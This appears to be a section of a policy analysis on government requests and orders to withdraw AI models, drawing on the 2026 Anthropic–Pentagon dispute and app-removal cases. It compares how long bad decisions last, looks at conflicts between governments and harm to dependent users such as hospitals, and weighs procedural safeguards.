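A developer judges a withdrawal request partly by who is making it. The president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" less than four months before officials asked the company to take down Fable 5 in June. Anthropic therefore had reason to wonder whether the request was really about safety. Such doubt lowers *p*, the developer's estimate of the chance that officials are right about the danger. An administration with that history could be right that a model is dangerous and still fail to persuade its developer. No court has ruled on the motive for the June directive.

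Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A company with that fear is more likely to accept a bad request. Thirty-eight people who work at AI companies also warned that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about risks.

Some trust survived the dispute. By April 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing joint projects with the company. After winning in August, Anthropic said it remained focused on "working productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Still, the dispute is a good reason to keep withdrawal decisions away from any department that is negotiating to buy the same company's models.

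### How long a bad decision lasts

Two of these four government actions were informal demands, and two were formal measures that a court could review directly:

| Government action | First court decision on it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand to remove ICEBlock | None after 13 months | Dismissal request undecided |
| Demands to remove Eyes Up and the Facebook group | Injunction after about six months | Settled, with a permanent injunction |
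| Government-wide ban on Anthropic | Suspended after 27 days | Ruled illegal |
| Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 act | Suspension refused after 36 days | Upheld; rehearing requested |

Companies can refuse a bad request, but one they accept may keep a model offline much longer than a bad order would. Suppose developers refuse nine bad requests out of ten, and each one they accept keeps a model offline for 400 days, a little less than ICEBlock has been gone. The average bad request then keeps a model offline for 40 days. Every bad order takes effect, but if a judge canceled it at hour 72, as in the illustrative timetable, the model would be offline for about two and a half days. If the order instead lasted 45 days, like the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, it would keep the model offline slightly longer than the average bad request.

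An AI developer would want its product back much sooner than Apple wanted ICEBlock. If the developer restored the model after 30 days, the average for requests would fall to three days, about the same as for orders with fast review. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how quickly the decision gets independent review. It also assumes that the reviewer recognizes a mistake, but the two courts in the Anthropic dispute disagreed even though Michael's memo was central to both cases.

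### Requests from several governments

A developer may also receive conflicting requests, as when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to hold models back from British testers. Courts have dealt with similar conflicts over search results and videos. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. In 2024 the social network X blocked footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church for users in Australia, but an Australian regulator wanted it removed worldwide. A judge refused to extend a temporary order covering the rest of the world.

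Developers can often avoid a conflict by complying country by country, for example when a chatbot breaks one country's privacy law. This approach fails for a model that helps people attack hospitals, because an attacker in one country can use it against a hospital in another.

The hardest conflict would arise if one government ordered a worldwide shutdown while another ordered the developer to keep serving its hospitals. The developer would break the law whatever it did, and would probably side with the government that has more power over it, as it would with conflicting requests. European companies faced a similar conflict over Iran. EU law forbids them to comply with certain American sanctions, but many left Iran anyway because they feared American penalties more. The United States has the most power over most frontier developers, so a British or European hospital can't count on its own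 government to keep a model running.

Governments could prevent some of these conflicts by agreeing to warn one another before a worldwide withdrawal and to exempt named hospitals and emergency services where that is safe. They should also specify which countries a request covers. Otherwise the developer has to guess, and a cautious developer will shut the model down everywhere.

### People who depend on the model

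A sudden withdrawal harms users even if officials are right about the danger, so officials should take that harm into account in every case. The government faced this problem as a customer in March 2026, when Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. The administration called the company a threat to national security but insisted that it keep supplying the military during that period.

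Other agencies cut access within days. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which should be done before a cutoff. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models. One of Anthropic's business partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival's model.

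A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gives some idea of the danger to hospitals. On July 19, 2024, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could check, some affecting patient records and fetal monitoring. CrowdStrike disputes the findings. Losing a chatbot would usually be less serious, since the computers would still work and an older model might be available. But it could be as serious in a hospital that used the model to sort urgent cases and whose staff no longer practiced sorting them without it.

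### Comparing safeguards

Five safeguards could make bad requests and orders rarer or shorter:

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Factual errors that the developer can correct | Officials can write a respectable reason for a bad decision |
| A named official | Pressure that nobody has to answer for | The official may be following someone else's instructions |
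| Later publication | Secret arrangements between officials and companies | Comes too late for users already harmed |
| An expiry date | Restrictions that outlast their purpose | Officials may keep renewing them |
| Independent review | Weak evidence and improper motives | Judges often defer on national security |

Written reasons would have helped Anthropic most in March, when it received the Pentagon's full written determination ten days after suing, on March 19. Lin found that Anthropic could readily have corrected the department's misunderstanding about access to installed models. The law also required the department to consider less drastic measures first, and she found no sign in its records that it had. Without that written requirement, she would have had fewer legal standards to apply to the department's decision.

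Requests in particular benefit from a named official and later publication. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amended Complaint* (2026) in Aaron's lawsuit lists ten unknown officials as "John Doe" because he doesn't know who else dealt with Apple. Aaron, Hodges and Rosado could connect the removals to the government largely because Bondi and other officials publicly took credit for them. If the officials had kept quiet, the three would have had the same difficulty making that connection as the users in *Murthy*. If officials had to publish each request within a few months, people harmed by one wouldn't have to depend on officials taking credit for it.

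An expiry date is especially valuable because it works even if nobody sues. Apple's removal of ICEBlock has no end date, and Hegseth meant his designation to be permanent. If every request lapsed after seven days unless an official renewed it in writing, the average bad request in the earlier example would deprive users of the model for 0.7 days instead of 40. That would make requests safer than orders if developers restored their models when the week ended. A frightened developer might not, because it could assume officials still wanted the model offline.

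Only an independent reviewer can overrule officials who are determined to go ahead. A judge can do this for an order, but federal judges can decide only real disputes, so they couldn't review a request that the developer had accepted and nobody else had challenged. Congress could have such requests reviewed by an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. It would have to protect that person from dismissal, because Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025.
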